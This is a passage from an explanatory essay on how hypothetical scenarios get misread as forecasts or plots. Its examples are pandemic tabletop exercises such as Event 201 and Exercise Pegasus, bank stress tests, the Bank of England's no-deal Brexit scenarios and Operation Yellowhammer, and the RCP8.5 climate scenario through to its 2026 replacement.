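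Bayes' rule makes the difficulty plain. Suppose a match this close had a 5 per cent chance of arising innocently and was certain if the organisers were plotting. An observer who had thought a plot had a 1-in-10,000 chance should now put it at about 1 in 500, and can forget about it. A deeply distrustful observer who had started at 10 per cent should move to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.69

or 69 per cent. The two have seen the same exercise and the same pandemic. The disclaimer moves neither of them, because it was about as likely from honest organisers as from dishonest ones.

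Other evidence can distinguish the two cases. Plotters would have had little reason to broadcast their rehearsal or include the head of China's disease control agency. Two days after the exercise, Avian Flu Diary (2019), a blog about infectious diseases, posted the text of the scenario, including the Brazilian pigs, so anyone can check that the Center did not alter it afterwards. These facts should lower a distrustful reader's estimate well below 69 per cent.

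The Center's exercise pages now open with a notice that the scenario and modelling inputs were fictional and that the exercise is a training resource. Further down, the Event 201 page still describes the pandemic as "hypothetical, but scientifically plausible". Both descriptions are accurate. The virus had to be plausible for officials to spend a morning on the exercise. The notice is for people who arrive from a social media post and may read only the top of the page.

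### Dates, place names and famous guests

Two other scenarios from the same Center drew accusations even though no pandemic matched them. *The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2017) is a training story for health officials who have to talk to the public about new drugs and vaccines. It begins in mid-October 2025 with three deaths in a church congregation in St. Paul, Minnesota, after members return from the Philippines. Laboratory tests reveal a new coronavirus. Health officials first estimate that it kills 4.7 per cent of patients, then lower the figure to 0.6 per cent once they can count mild cases, much as the swine flu modellers had to do in 2009.

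The team chose the scenario's years first so they could ask which social trends would matter by then. They picked two, access to information technology and the splintering of society into groups, and combined them into four possible worlds. They set the story in the "echo chamber" world, where everybody is online and most people listen only to those who agree with them. They added realistic details, including social media posts, a president named Randall Archer, and a government health alert dated 15 December 2025 with a time and a serial number.

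The Johns Hopkins report on a 2025 SPARS pandemic opens with a disclaimer that the germ, the characters and the news extracts are "entirely fictional", and its preface says the story is not meant to predict events. Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report on the 2025 SPARS pandemic isn't evidence* reported that an Instagram video in January 2024 nevertheless presented it as proof that "they already have the pandemic planned". The fact-checkers explained that the story looks real because officials would learn nothing from an unrealistic one. That is right, but it leaves planners with a lasting problem, because the realism that makes a rehearsal useful also makes a fictional government alert convincing when somebody crops out the rest.

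The Center held the Catastrophic Contagion exercise in Brussels on 23 October 2022, with the World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation as partners. Ten current and former health ministers and senior officials took part, along with Bill Gates. The Center's page describes the scenario as a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19 that mostly strikes children and young people. The Canadian news site Western Standard put the scenario's toll at a billion cases and 20 million deaths, 15 million of them children.

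This time, people were suspicious of the exercise before any outbreak. *Catastrophic Contagion* (2022), an article in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, reminded readers that COVID-19 had followed the earlier exercise. On 26 December 2022 Clayton and Natali Morris, hosts of the YouTube programme Redacted, told viewers that Gates and the WHO had "announced when we will see the next pandemic". The scenario was set in 2025, with an outbreak in South America, and Science Feedback's *Simulation exercises such as "Catastrophic Contagion" are a normal part* (2023) records that the hosts advised people to plan their trips around it. Gayathri Loka, of the fact-checking site Logically Facts, examined a post that presented photographs of the meeting and a video of people discussing the invented disease as proof of a plan.

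Readers can mistake a year on a scenario's cover for a timetable, or an invented news clip for real news once it is separated from its caption. Famous sponsors also give people someone to blame. It would be much harder to build a story about a hidden plan around a little-known county health department, however grim its scenario. But a scenario doesn't need all these features to attract such claims. Full Fact's *Covid-19 pandemic was not planned by Rockefeller Foundation* dealt with an older scenario that, unlike COVID-19, had its worst effects in Africa and Southeast Asia. People circulated false text about an "Operation Lockstep" to cover the mismatch.

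The scenarios' dates made it possible to test the claim that a pandemic was scheduled. No new coronavirus broke out in St. Paul in October 2025, there is no President Archer, and 2025 ended without a pandemic from South America. This counts heavily against the people who made that claim, but not against the planners, who had made no forecast.

### Exercise Pegasus and the Kent outbreak

Britain held its largest pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025, after the Covid inquiry had called for regular ones. The government had announced it that January (Government Business, *UK to hold largest ever national pandemic response exercise*), and the health minister Ashley Dalton gave Parliament the dates two days before it began. Dalton (2025) told MPs that experts thought another pandemic was a case of "when, not if". Readers could easily confuse that safe forecast with the exercise's scenario, which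 was about one invented virus.

Officials had avoided some of the features that caused trouble before. The virus came from an imaginary island, and ministers promised to publish the findings. But on 4 November the government said in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the fictional virus was an enterovirus, one of a group that usually causes mild illness but "can lead to serious conditions such as meningitis".

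In March 2026 meningitis B broke out among young people in Kent. Two people died, and doctors had recorded 29 cases by 20 March. Social media users found the sentence from November and a Kent County Council paper about the exercise, and shared screenshots of the sentence as evidence of a hidden connection. Full Fact's *What was Exercise Pegasus* (2026) reported that such posts had thousands of shares in total, and that many hinted at a link without saying what it was. One post called the overlap "probably not a coincidence". A local news site, Shepway Vox's *Kent Meningitis Outbreak* (2026), rejected any conspiracy but still called the overlap "hard to ignore".

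The exercise and the outbreak overlapped only in a symptom, meningitis, and a county, Kent. Many germs can cause meningitis, an inflammation around the brain. A bacterium caused the Kent outbreak, while the exercise had used a virus. Kent was in the documents because local emergency bodies all over the country took part, and many other councils published similar papers. Planning for such an outbreak was not unusual either. The disaster planner Lucy Easthope told the New Statesman (2026) that meningitis was "a classic scenario" in university exercises.

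When a single word is enough for a match, matches become common. By the Event 201 organisers' own count of 200 epidemics a year, about 50 occur in any three months. If only one in a hundred shares some memorable detail with a given exercise, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39

or 39 per cent, and longer still gaps also count for people who are looking for a link. The Kent outbreak came more than four months after the last day of the exercise.

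The government told Full Fact that the claims were "conspiracy theory nonsense". Its spokesperson also pointed out, more usefully for worried parents in Canterbury, that the exercise had covered the whole country and concerned a different disease.

British planners keep publishing scenarios that later events could match. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency released scenarios that include tiger mosquitoes settling in London and in ports on the south coast, and causing the first dengue infections caught in Britain. The agency said that these were not predictions of the most likely outcomes, and *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, included the warning. If dengue does reach London, the scenario will look prophetic to anyone who doesn't know that the mosquito's spread through Europe had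 made it an obvious thing to plan for.

### What the organisers lost

The clearest record of abuse concerns modellers rather than the people who ran exercises. Imperial College London said that people had threatened and abused its staff, in a statement Full Fact quoted when it exposed a forged memo. The memo, written in Neil Ferguson's name, described plans for a permanent lockdown. The Event 201 team faced serious public accusations, which the Center had to answer in the first weeks of a real pandemic, when its staff had more urgent work. There is no similarly clear account of threats against them, but that may only be because nobody has published one.

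Governments and funders continued to support the Center. Its director, Tom Inglesby, joined the Biden administration's COVID-19 work as an adviser in 2021, and Avril Haines, who had played in Event 201, became director of US national intelligence the same year. The WHO and the Gates Foundation chose to run Catastrophic Contagion with the Center after two years of accusations. These people already knew what a tabletop exercise was, so their support is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Studies of public trust in the Center before and after January 2020 would settle the question, but none seems to exist.

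The Kent rumours did not end large exercises in Britain. A minister had told the House of Lords that January that the government would hold one major exercise a year and publish its findings, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. Each phase of Pegasus had involved 6,000 professionals, and the planners had also consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups. An exercise on that scale would be almost impossible to keep secret, and trying to do so would have given the people who started the rumour better evidence than a sentence about enteroviruses.

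## Bank stress tests and the no-deal Brexit scenarios

Central banks publish hypothetical crises every year, and hardly anyone accuses them of predicting or plotting one. On 28 November 2018 the Bank of England published two. One was the recession scenario in its usual stress test of British banks. The other described what might happen if Britain left the European Union without an agreement, and by that evening a prominent Conservative MP was calling it "project hysteria".

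### Inside a stress test

The Federal Reserve published the final scenario for its 2026 stress test in February. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, output shrinks by 4.6 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices fall by 58 per cent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026), the Fed feeds the scenario and financial data supplied by each bank into its own models, which estimate what each bank would earn and lose over nine quarters.

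The result that matters most is the bank's capital ratio. Capital is roughly the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The ratio divides capital by the bank's assets, with riskier loans counting for more. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets on this measure and £13 billion of capital. If it loses £4 billion on bad loans and earns £2 billion from the rest of its business, its ratio falls from 13 per cent to

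(13 − 4 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.11

or 11 per cent.

American banks must keep a capital ratio of at least 4.5 per cent. The large banks' combined ratio was about 12.8 per cent at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) list how far the imaginary recession would lower each bank's ratio, for example by 0.8 percentage points at American Express and 2.5 at Ally. All 32 banks stayed above the minimum in the test.

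The Federal Reserve uses stress test results to help decide how much capital each bank must hold, so a bank that does badly usually has to hold more. In 2026 it made an exception and left the requirements unchanged until 2027, when it will run the test with models revised after public comment (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Passing a stress test is evidence only about how a bank would cope with recessions that resemble the scenario. In the Fed's 2025 and 2026 scenarios, short-term interest rates fall almost to zero. In the Bank of England's 2025 test, they rise to 8 per cent as gas prices quadruple and world trade shrinks by a fifth. A bank could cope well with one of these recessions and badly with the other.

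### Why routine scenarios cause no alarm

News reports of these tests usually focus on the banks. The headline of ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026) said that large banks could withstand an economic shock. Tuahene's *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025), published on the trade site Mortgage Solutions, kept the condition in its headline and reported that the six biggest British lenders had passed. The test result is news in itself, so journalists can leave the recession in the background.

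Repetition also helps people see that the scenarios are not forecasts. The Fed's 2025 scenario had output falling by 7.8 per cent and share prices by 50 per cent. If these were forecasts, the Fed had become much more optimistic about output within a year and more pessimistic about shares. Anyone who follows the tests sees a new hypothetical recession every year, usually while the economy is growing, and learns to treat it as a test of the banks. The numbers have an obvious use as well, since they help to set a rule that banks must obey.

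Careful wording probably matters less. Credit Strategy's *Bank of England launches latest bank capital stress test* reported that under the scenario British output "is expected to fall by five percent". That is worded like a forecast, but the rest of the article makes clear that the subject is a test of banks. Readers of Credit Strategy and the ABA Banking Journal work in finance, so calm coverage there is only weak evidence of how the general public would react.

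Another reason is that nobody campaigns for a recession, so a recession scenario offends no political party, unlike the no-deal Brexit scenario that the Bank of England published in November 2018.

### Four versions of Brexit

Britain had voted in 2016 to leave the EU and was due to leave on 29 March 2019. The prime minister, Theresa May, had negotiated an agreement with a transition period until the end of 2020, during which trade would continue as before. MPs were to vote on the agreement on 11 December. If they rejected it, Britain might leave in March without an agreement or a transition. The MPs on the Treasury Committee, which oversees the Bank, had asked for an analysis of both possibilities.

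The Bank of England's *EU withdrawal scenarios and monetary and financial stability* (2018) described two scenarios with an agreement, "close" and "less close", and two without one, "disruptive" and "disorderly". Tariffs and customs checks began suddenly in both no-deal scenarios. In the disorderly one, Britain also lost the EU's trade deals with other countries, its ports could not cope with the new checks, and investors demanded higher returns for holding British assets, with some selling bonds and property in a hurry.

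The Bank set these two scenarios beside that year's stress test and the financial crisis of 2008:

| | Fall in output | Peak unemployment | Fall in house prices | Peak Bank interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive Brexit | 3% | 5.75% | 14% | 1.75% |
| Disorderly Brexit | 8% | 7.5% | 30% | 5.5% |
| 2018 stress test | 4.75% | 9.5% | 33% | 4% |
| 2008 financial crisis | 6.25% | 8% | 17% | 5.25% |

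The four extra assumptions account for five of the eight points of lost output. House prices fell further and unemployment rose higher in the routine stress test than in the disorderly Brexit. The test also included a global recession and £20 billion of costs from banks' past misconduct. It cut the big banks' combined capital ratio by 5.4 points, from about 14.7 per cent, whereas the disorderly Brexit cut it by about 2. About half of these banks' business was abroad, and their British operations alone would have lost about 4 points in that scenario. The Bank concluded that the banking system could keep lending even in a disorderly Brexit.

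The report's opening summary described the contents as "scenarios not forecasts". Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, said the same at the start of that day's press conference.

### "You dropped the 'F' word"

Some reporters still treated the Bank of England's Brexit scenarios as forecasts. The transcript of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2018) begins with a Sky News reporter asking Carney whether he was part of "Project Fear", a name that supporters of Brexit had given to economic warnings before the referendum. An ITV reporter asked about his "growth forecasts". When a Telegraph reporter also called the figures forecasts, Carney replied that they were "scenarios, scenarios, scenarios" and that she had "dropped the 'F' word".

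Earlier that autumn, Carney had briefed the cabinet in private about leaving the EU without a deal. According to The Week's *Mark Carney*, the headline from that meeting was a 35 per cent drop in house prices.

Coverage of the November report varied. Business Recorder's *Extreme Brexit could be worse than financial crisis for UK* (2018) kept both the condition and the "could" in its headline. HuffPost UK's *No-Deal Brexit* described the pound crashing and inflation soaring, and called the analysis a "prediction". It also put the whole 8 per cent fall in output in the first quarter of 2019, whereas in the scenario output takes about a year to fall 8 per cent from its level in that quarter. The Independent's *Brexit* reported Carney's explanation that the worst case was not the most likely outcome, but its headline called it a forecast.

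Charlie Elphicke, a Conservative on the Treasury Committee, also treated the Bank of England's worst-case scenario as a prediction. Holyrood's *Bank of England preparing for the worst* quotes his complaint that Carney had recently said interest rates could fall after a no-deal Brexit and "today he says they will rise". Carney had not said they would rise. The scenario's 5.5 per cent rate came from a formula that raises rates mechanically when inflation is too high, and the Bank stated in the same report that its real response could go in either direction.

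### What the critics had against it

Some economists thought the numbers were too extreme. The Nobel prizewinner Paul Krugman called them "extremely high". Andrew Sentance, who once helped set interest rates at the Bank, told the Treasury Committee that the Bank had "thrown in the kitchen sink", and that raising rates to 5.5 per cent in a recession was "totally implausible".

Carney answered on 4 December (House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). He more or less accepted that the scenario included everything that could go wrong, because after the financial crisis Parliament had given the Bank the job of testing banks against extreme conditions. That is a fair reply to the objection that the scenario was unlikely, but it does not address Krugman's doubt that even a very bad Brexit would do that much damage.

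The Bank's evidence for its assumptions was mixed. Carney said published estimates of how far productivity falls when trade falls by 1 per cent ranged from 0.16 to 0.75 per cent, and that the Bank had used 0.25, near the bottom. But the Bank also assumed that new trade barriers would reduce productivity faster than removing old ones had raised it. Its only close precedent was New Zealand, which lost its privileged access to the British market in 1973. Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor, admitted at the press conference that the Bank was less sure about the speed of the effect than about its eventual size.

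Others argued that the Bank had been wrong before. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who led a group of Eurosceptic Conservative MPs, said Carney had warned of a recession if Britain voted to leave. Mervyn King, Carney's predecessor as governor, made a similar charge against official projections in general. Bloomberg's *King Slams Brexit Deal in Column Decrying May's 'Incompetence'* (2018) quotes him as saying they were intended to scare voters and had "subsequently proved wrong".

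Asked about this, Carney replied that the Bank had expected the pound to fall, inflation to rise and growth to slow, and that all this had happened. Output was about 1 per cent below the Bank's forecast from before the referendum. Carney did not mention the recession, which had not happened. Critics could fairly hold that against him as a reason to doubt the Bank's judgement about Brexit in general, but it did not make the new scenario a forecast.

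The remaining complaint was that the Bank should have stayed out of the argument. King said it saddened him to see the Bank drawn in. Carney called this criticism "entirely unfair", because the committee had demanded the analysis, and its chair, Nicky Morgan, immediately agreed with him. The Bank had been running no-deal scenarios for two years without publishing them, saying only that its normal stress test was severe enough to cover a disorderly Brexit.

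Carney's defence of publication is convincing, but his claim to take no side was harder for his opponents to accept. He told the press conference that the Bank was giving MPs no advice, but he also said in his opening remarks (Bank of England, *Press Conference*, 2018) that securing a transition period would minimise the damage to the economy. May's agreement was the only one on offer that included a transition period, and MPs were about to vote on it. A central bank can reasonably point out that time to prepare is useful, but in that fortnight it sounded like an argument for the prime minister.

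Morgan also asked how likely the two no-deal scenarios were. Carney gave no number, but said the probability of everything going wrong at once was low and that MPs were better placed than he was to judge whether Britain would leave without a deal.

People with money at stake seem to have understood him. Elphicke pointed to evidence that investors had not raised their expectations for interest rates, and asked whether they found the warnings incredible. Carney replied that markets price what they think is most likely. If investors had given the disorderly scenario a 2 per cent chance, and it meant interest rates 4.5 points higher than otherwise, their average expectation would have risen by

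0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09

points, which is hardly visible. Calm markets were therefore consistent with believing the Bank completely.

### Operation Yellowhammer

Parliament rejected May's agreement, and the EU postponed Britain's departure to 31 October 2019. Boris Johnson, who became prime minister in July, promised to leave on that date with or without a deal. Operation Yellowhammer was the code name for the government's no-deal preparations. In August someone leaked a Yellowhammer paper to the Sunday Times. It warned of shortages of food, fuel and medicine, civil unrest, and delays of up to two and a half days for lorries crossing the Channel.

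The leaked copy was headed "BASE SCENARIO". Davies (2019), reporting the leak for ABC News in *Leaked 'no-deal' Brexit report warns of civil unrest and food supply disruptions*, took this to mean the minimum the government expected. Ministers said it was a worst case. In September MPs voted by 311 to 302 to make the government publish the paper, which it did that week. The published copy, the UK government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019), is headed "HMG Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions", the same term the health planners used. The opening paragraphs of the two copies are otherwise nearly identical, so it looked as if someone had changed the label to suit the argument.

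DW's *UK government publishes Brexit worst-case scenario* reported that Michael Gove, the minister in charge of no-deal planning, wrote that the Yellowhammer paper was not "a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The UK government's *Yellowhammer factsheet* (2019) said that some versions had used "base scenario" for the fixed starting points, such as the date of departure and Britain's new status as a country outside the EU, and that officials had then built the worst-case assumptions on top of these. The Scottish Government objected that its own copy was called a base scenario. The UK government replied that a note sent with the paper had defined a planning assumption as the reasonable worst case.

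This explanation makes sense, because the paper depended on two separate uncertainties. One was whether Britain would leave without a deal, and the other was how bad things would then be. Suppose the chance of no deal was 30 per cent, and the chance that disruption would then be as bad as the paper described was 10 per cent. The chance of seeing that disruption was

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

or 3 per cent. Someone who took "base scenario" to mean the middling result of no deal would have put the second chance at about 50 per cent, and the total at 15.

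In most economic planning, the base case is the one planners expect, so few people would guess that a "base scenario" was the foundation of a worst case. The government caused this confusion itself, and its attempt to keep the paper private made its later explanation look like an excuse. Publishing an estimate of how likely the disruption was would have helped more than changing the heading.

### A condition that never held

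Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 with an agreement and a transition period, and a trade deal took effect on 1 January 2021. The sudden departure without an agreement described in the no-deal scenarios never happened.

Britain left with a deal, so events cannot show how accurate the Bank's no-deal scenarios were. What happened cannot settle, for example, whether the disorderly scenario was sound or doubled the damage that leaving without a deal would have caused. The condition behind the Ebola projection did hold for a time, so that projection could be compared with events in the early weeks.

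Scoring the Bank's disorderly scenario as a forecast, without its no-deal condition, gives meaningless results. British output fell by about a tenth in 2020, more than in the scenario, but the pandemic caused the fall. House prices rose. A reader who ignored the condition would credit the Bank with foreseeing the slump and fault it for getting house prices wrong.

The warnings may have helped to prevent the no-deal exit that would have tested them. MPs passed laws in 2019 to stop the government leaving the EU without a deal, and some MPs may have had the Bank's figures or Yellowhammer in mind. But many had opposed a no-deal Brexit long before either appeared, so the effect could have been small.

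Critics called the scenarios wrong in November 2018, four months before Britain was due to leave, when there was no outcome to compare them with. Some of their criticism concerned assumptions, which people can dispute before events happen. King, for example, thought that long delays at the border were improbable. Some of it was a judgement carried over from 2016, when officials had made real forecasts. A statement that a policy could reduce output by 8 per cent also sounds like an attack on the policy, even if the speaker keeps repeating that it is a worst case. Someone who wanted to leave without a deal had a reason to dispute it that nobody has for disputing the recession in the Fed's annual stress test.

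No survey among these sources measured whether the Bank lost trust over the affair. The Bank has continued its ordinary stress tests, and journalists still report them as news about banks.

One of the Bank's scenarios, a "less close" version of May's agreement, assumed that Britain would trade with the EU without tariffs but with customs checks from January 2021, which is roughly what happened. In that scenario, output at the end of 2023 was 3.75 per cent below its pre-referendum path. Checking that figure would require separating the effect of Brexit from those of the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis.

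## The RCP8.5 climate scenario

RCP8.5, the best-known worst case in climate science, was conditional on governments doing nothing to limit greenhouse gas emissions for the rest of the century, just as the Bank of England's disorderly Brexit scenario was conditional on Britain leaving the EU without a deal. Politicians who distrust climate science now call RCP8.5 a failed forecast. Scientists contributed to this criticism by describing the scenario as "business as usual" in hundreds of research papers.

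### How modellers build an emissions scenario

A climate model can calculate how the planet responds to greenhouse gases, but not how much gas people will emit. For that, climate scientists depend on energy researchers, who use integrated assessment models that link population, the economy, energy supply and land use. The researchers choose assumptions about births, economic growth and technology, and the model calculates the cheapest mix of fuels that would meet demand and the resulting emissions.

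The carbon dioxide from energy use is the product of four quantities:

population × income per person × energy used per dollar × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, made pessimistic assumptions about most of these. They assumed that the population would reach 12 billion by 2100 and that average income would stay low, at about $20,000 a person. Energy use per dollar would fall by 0.5 per cent a year, half the rate between 1940 and 2000. If it fell at the old rate instead, the same economy a century later would need only

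(0.99 ÷ 0.995)^100 = 0.60

times as much energy, or 40 per cent less. Clean technology would also improve slowly while easily reached oil and gas ran short, so the world would turn to coal and use almost ten times as much of it by 2100.

The 8.5 refers to radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. In this scenario, forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, compared with pre-industrial times. The IPCC's best estimate for 2011 was 2.3. Some people mistake the 8.5 for degrees of warming. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate under RCP8.5 of 4.3°C above pre-industrial temperatures for 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

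### Only one pathway without climate policy

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". According to Hausfather (2019), *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010 to finish their work in time for the IPCC's 2013 report, and nobody could write detailed stories about population, trade and technology that quickly. Researchers instead started by picking four levels of forcing for 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5) and chose an existing scenario to illustrate each. Other teams were to write the stories in parallel and combine them with the pathways by 2012, but they didn't publish the stories until 2017.

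RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways modelled without policies to cut emissions, so it was the obvious choice to represent inaction for anyone comparing it with climate action. The researchers who designed the pathways had warned against this comparison, because the four came from different models with different assumptions. Some of the extra warming in RCP8.5 compared with RCP2.6 comes from its larger population and slower technical progress rather than from the lack of climate policy.

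The designers had also said that RCP8.5 was at the high end. Its forcing was higher than in about 90 per cent of published no-policy scenarios. This does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10 per cent chance of happening, because the published scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, and all of them depended on governments never adopting a climate policy.

Detlef van Vuuren, the Dutch scientist who led the paper introducing the pathways, told Hausfather why a figure lower than 8.5 was more likely even without climate policy. A world reaches 8.5 only if several things push emissions up together, such as fast population growth and heavy coal use. Many more combinations lead to 6 or 7, including middling assumptions about everything and mixtures of high and low ones. The planners who multiplied one pessimistic flu assumption by another had made their scenario improbable in the same way.

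### Where "business as usual" came from

The "business as usual" label came from the modellers. Keywan Riahi and colleagues wrote in 2011 that their scenario depicted a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant that it had slow progress and high energy demand compared with other futures without climate policy. To an outsider, "conservative" could easily suggest a cautious estimate that the real outcome would probably exceed. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant by business as usual there.

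Climate modellers took up the phrase without the qualification, as did researchers who study the effects of warming on crops, cities and health. According to Hausfather, hundreds of papers published after the IPCC's 2013 report called RCP8.5 business as usual. The US Fourth National Climate Assessment, an official report on how warming will affect the country, went further and claimed that emissions were tracking the scenario. Glen Peters, a Norway-based researcher who compares emissions with scenarios every year, replied that every scenario looks on track in its early years because modellers start them all from the same base year.

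"Business as usual" also had several meanings. According to *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017), many climate scientists used it to mean that emissions would keep growing as they had since 1950. Energy modellers tended to prefer "reference case", meaning a possible society that takes no explicit steps to control emissions. A reader who applied the first meaning to RCP8.5 would conclude that coal use would rise at least fivefold by default.

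Specialists read RCP8.5 as a prediction in published papers, and peer reviewers let the mistake through. In the earlier cases, planners could usually say that journalists had dropped their caveats. Here the caveats were lost when one group of scientists used another's numbers without reading much about where they came from. Peters thought that by 2019 very few modellers still understood why the pathways existed.

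Many scientists had good reasons to run RCP8.5. Strong warming stands out more clearly from natural variation in the weather, which makes it easier to see in a model which changes humans cause. Using the same high scenario as earlier projects also made results easier to compare. For a paper on how the oceans absorb heat, RCP8.5 only has to supply strong warming. How the scenario was labelled mattered in studies that reported future damage as what would happen unless governments acted.

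### The argument over coal

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, of the University of British Columbia, examined the 200 no-policy scenarios from 14 models that the IPCC had collected for its previous assessment. Almost every modelling team expected the world to return to coal. The world produced about 150 exajoules of coal in 2016 (an exajoule is a unit of energy). Production in 2100 was 500 exajoules in the median scenario and 360 in the scenario a fifth of the way up the range.

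Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced this expectation to a 1997 theory by Hans-Holger Rogner. Geologists know of far more coal than companies can mine at a profit. Rogner proposed that miners learn as they extract, so each decade of mining makes poorer deposits worth exploiting, until most of the coal in the ground counts as usable. Nobody had tested this against the record of real mines. An earlier working paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, noted that older energy studies had also assumed reserves of 300 years or more at current rates of use, which made coal a virtually unlimited fallback. Energy forecasters had been overestimating future coal use since the 1970s.

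Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and that researchers should not prioritize it or use it as a policy benchmark. Reaching it would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, compared with almost tenfold in the original paper and the 6.5 times that Hausfather gives. The estimates start from different years, which explains part of the gap, since world coal use rose by nearly half in the decade before 2011.

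Their finding weakens the argument from percentiles. If most modelling teams relied on one untested theory of coal, their scenarios were not independent, and the 90th percentile of a biased collection could lie well beyond anything plausible. The theory could still be correct, though, and the paper acknowledged that modellers might find another route to 8.5. Other specialists were much less sure. Hausfather mentions a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 per cent chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that gave a 35 per cent chance of exceeding it.

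Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who writes on science policy, made the dispute more public. In a November 2017 column, reposted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2017), he called the coal paper hugely significant and wrote of "the politics of inconceivable scenarios". He criticized the research community for continuing to rely on a scenario that its own literature had undermined. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, later gave 2017 as the year when climate scientists should have changed course.

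Scientists could not have changed everything in 2017, because energy modellers were just finishing the next set of scenarios and climate centres needed until about 2020 to run them. That set included SSP5-8.5, a successor to RCP8.5 with the same forcing but a richer, less populous world burning even more fossil fuel. Only one of the five storylines the modellers tried could produce emissions that high. But the modellers could have given the scenario less prominence, and scientists could have dropped the phrase "business as usual" at once.

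### The comment in Nature and its critics

In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters published a comment in *Nature* asking scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible each year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. They expected current policies to lead to roughly 3°C of warming, and added that this did not make cutting emissions less urgent.

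Michael Mann, an American climate scientist, objected the same week in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). He complained that Hausfather had made a similar argument for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, and that the institute's founder had then relied on it in a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts. His worry about how people would use the comment was reasonable, but it is not evidence that the comment was mistaken.

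Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, suggested judging the problem of calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" by how much editing it would take to fix, from rewriting every paper to changing a sentence or two. In a 2020 post on the climate blog RealClimate, he wrote that dropping the phrase, as the IPCC had already suggested, was fine with him but not very substantive. How much the change matters depends on the paper. Suppose a study finds that a city would have 60 dangerously hot days a year under RCP8.5 and 25 under current policies. The study needs no correction if it presents the 60 as the result of extreme emissions, but as a forecast of the future without further action, that figure is more than twice as high as it should be.

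Other defenders argued that total emissions to date still matched the scenario. However, totals diverge slowly even when annual emissions follow different paths. Suppose one world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide every year, while another starts at that level and increases its emissions by 2 per cent a year. After ten years the totals are 400 and 438 billion tonnes, less than a tenth apart. After eighty they are 3,200 and 7,750. The difference is visible sooner in annual emissions. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, these roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and for the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5.

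The argument from carbon feedbacks is better. Warming can release more carbon dioxide and methane, for instance from thawing permafrost, so a given amount of human emissions may heat the planet more than energy modellers assume. When researchers ran climate models on RCP8.5's emissions and used them to calculate how much gas stayed in the air, forcing in 2100 averaged 8.75 instead of 8.5. The same effect could raise forcing in a lower scenario, but adding 0.25 to 4.5 would still leave it far below 8.5.

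Van Vuuren and others also defended testing extremes. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compared it to buying insurance, which people do because of the worst outcomes, not the likely ones (Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*). Banks face stress tests for the same reason. The comparison supports using RCP8.5 to test a dam but not calling it business as usual, since bank regulators don't describe their hypothetical recessions that way.

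### The 2026 replacement

Climate modelling centres run a common set of scenarios every six to eight years, in a project that the World Climate Research Programme coordinates. In April 2026 the committee that designs the scenarios published its plan for the next round, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). The committee wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Van Vuuren told Harvey that this outcome had not been certain. Some of the scientists involved had expected a more extreme top scenario.

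The committee defined a plausible scenario as one with a more than negligible chance of happening, and acknowledged that this is a subjective judgement. It gave no probabilities, because calculating them requires choices that researchers disagree on. Morris thinks the long-standing reluctance to assign probabilities is why people misread RCP8.5 so easily, and it leaves the new scenarios open to the same misreading. But Van Vuuren and colleagues called the top scenario "as high as plausible", expected it to be less likely than those in the middle, and wrote that it was clearly not a business-as-usual scenario. Pielke, a critic of the old set, also described it as an exploratory scenario and not a reference case.

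The final emissions figures came out on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Round | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | previous | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | new | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | new | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very low | new | 310 | 1.6°C |
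| SSP1-1.9 | previous | 110 | 1.5°C |

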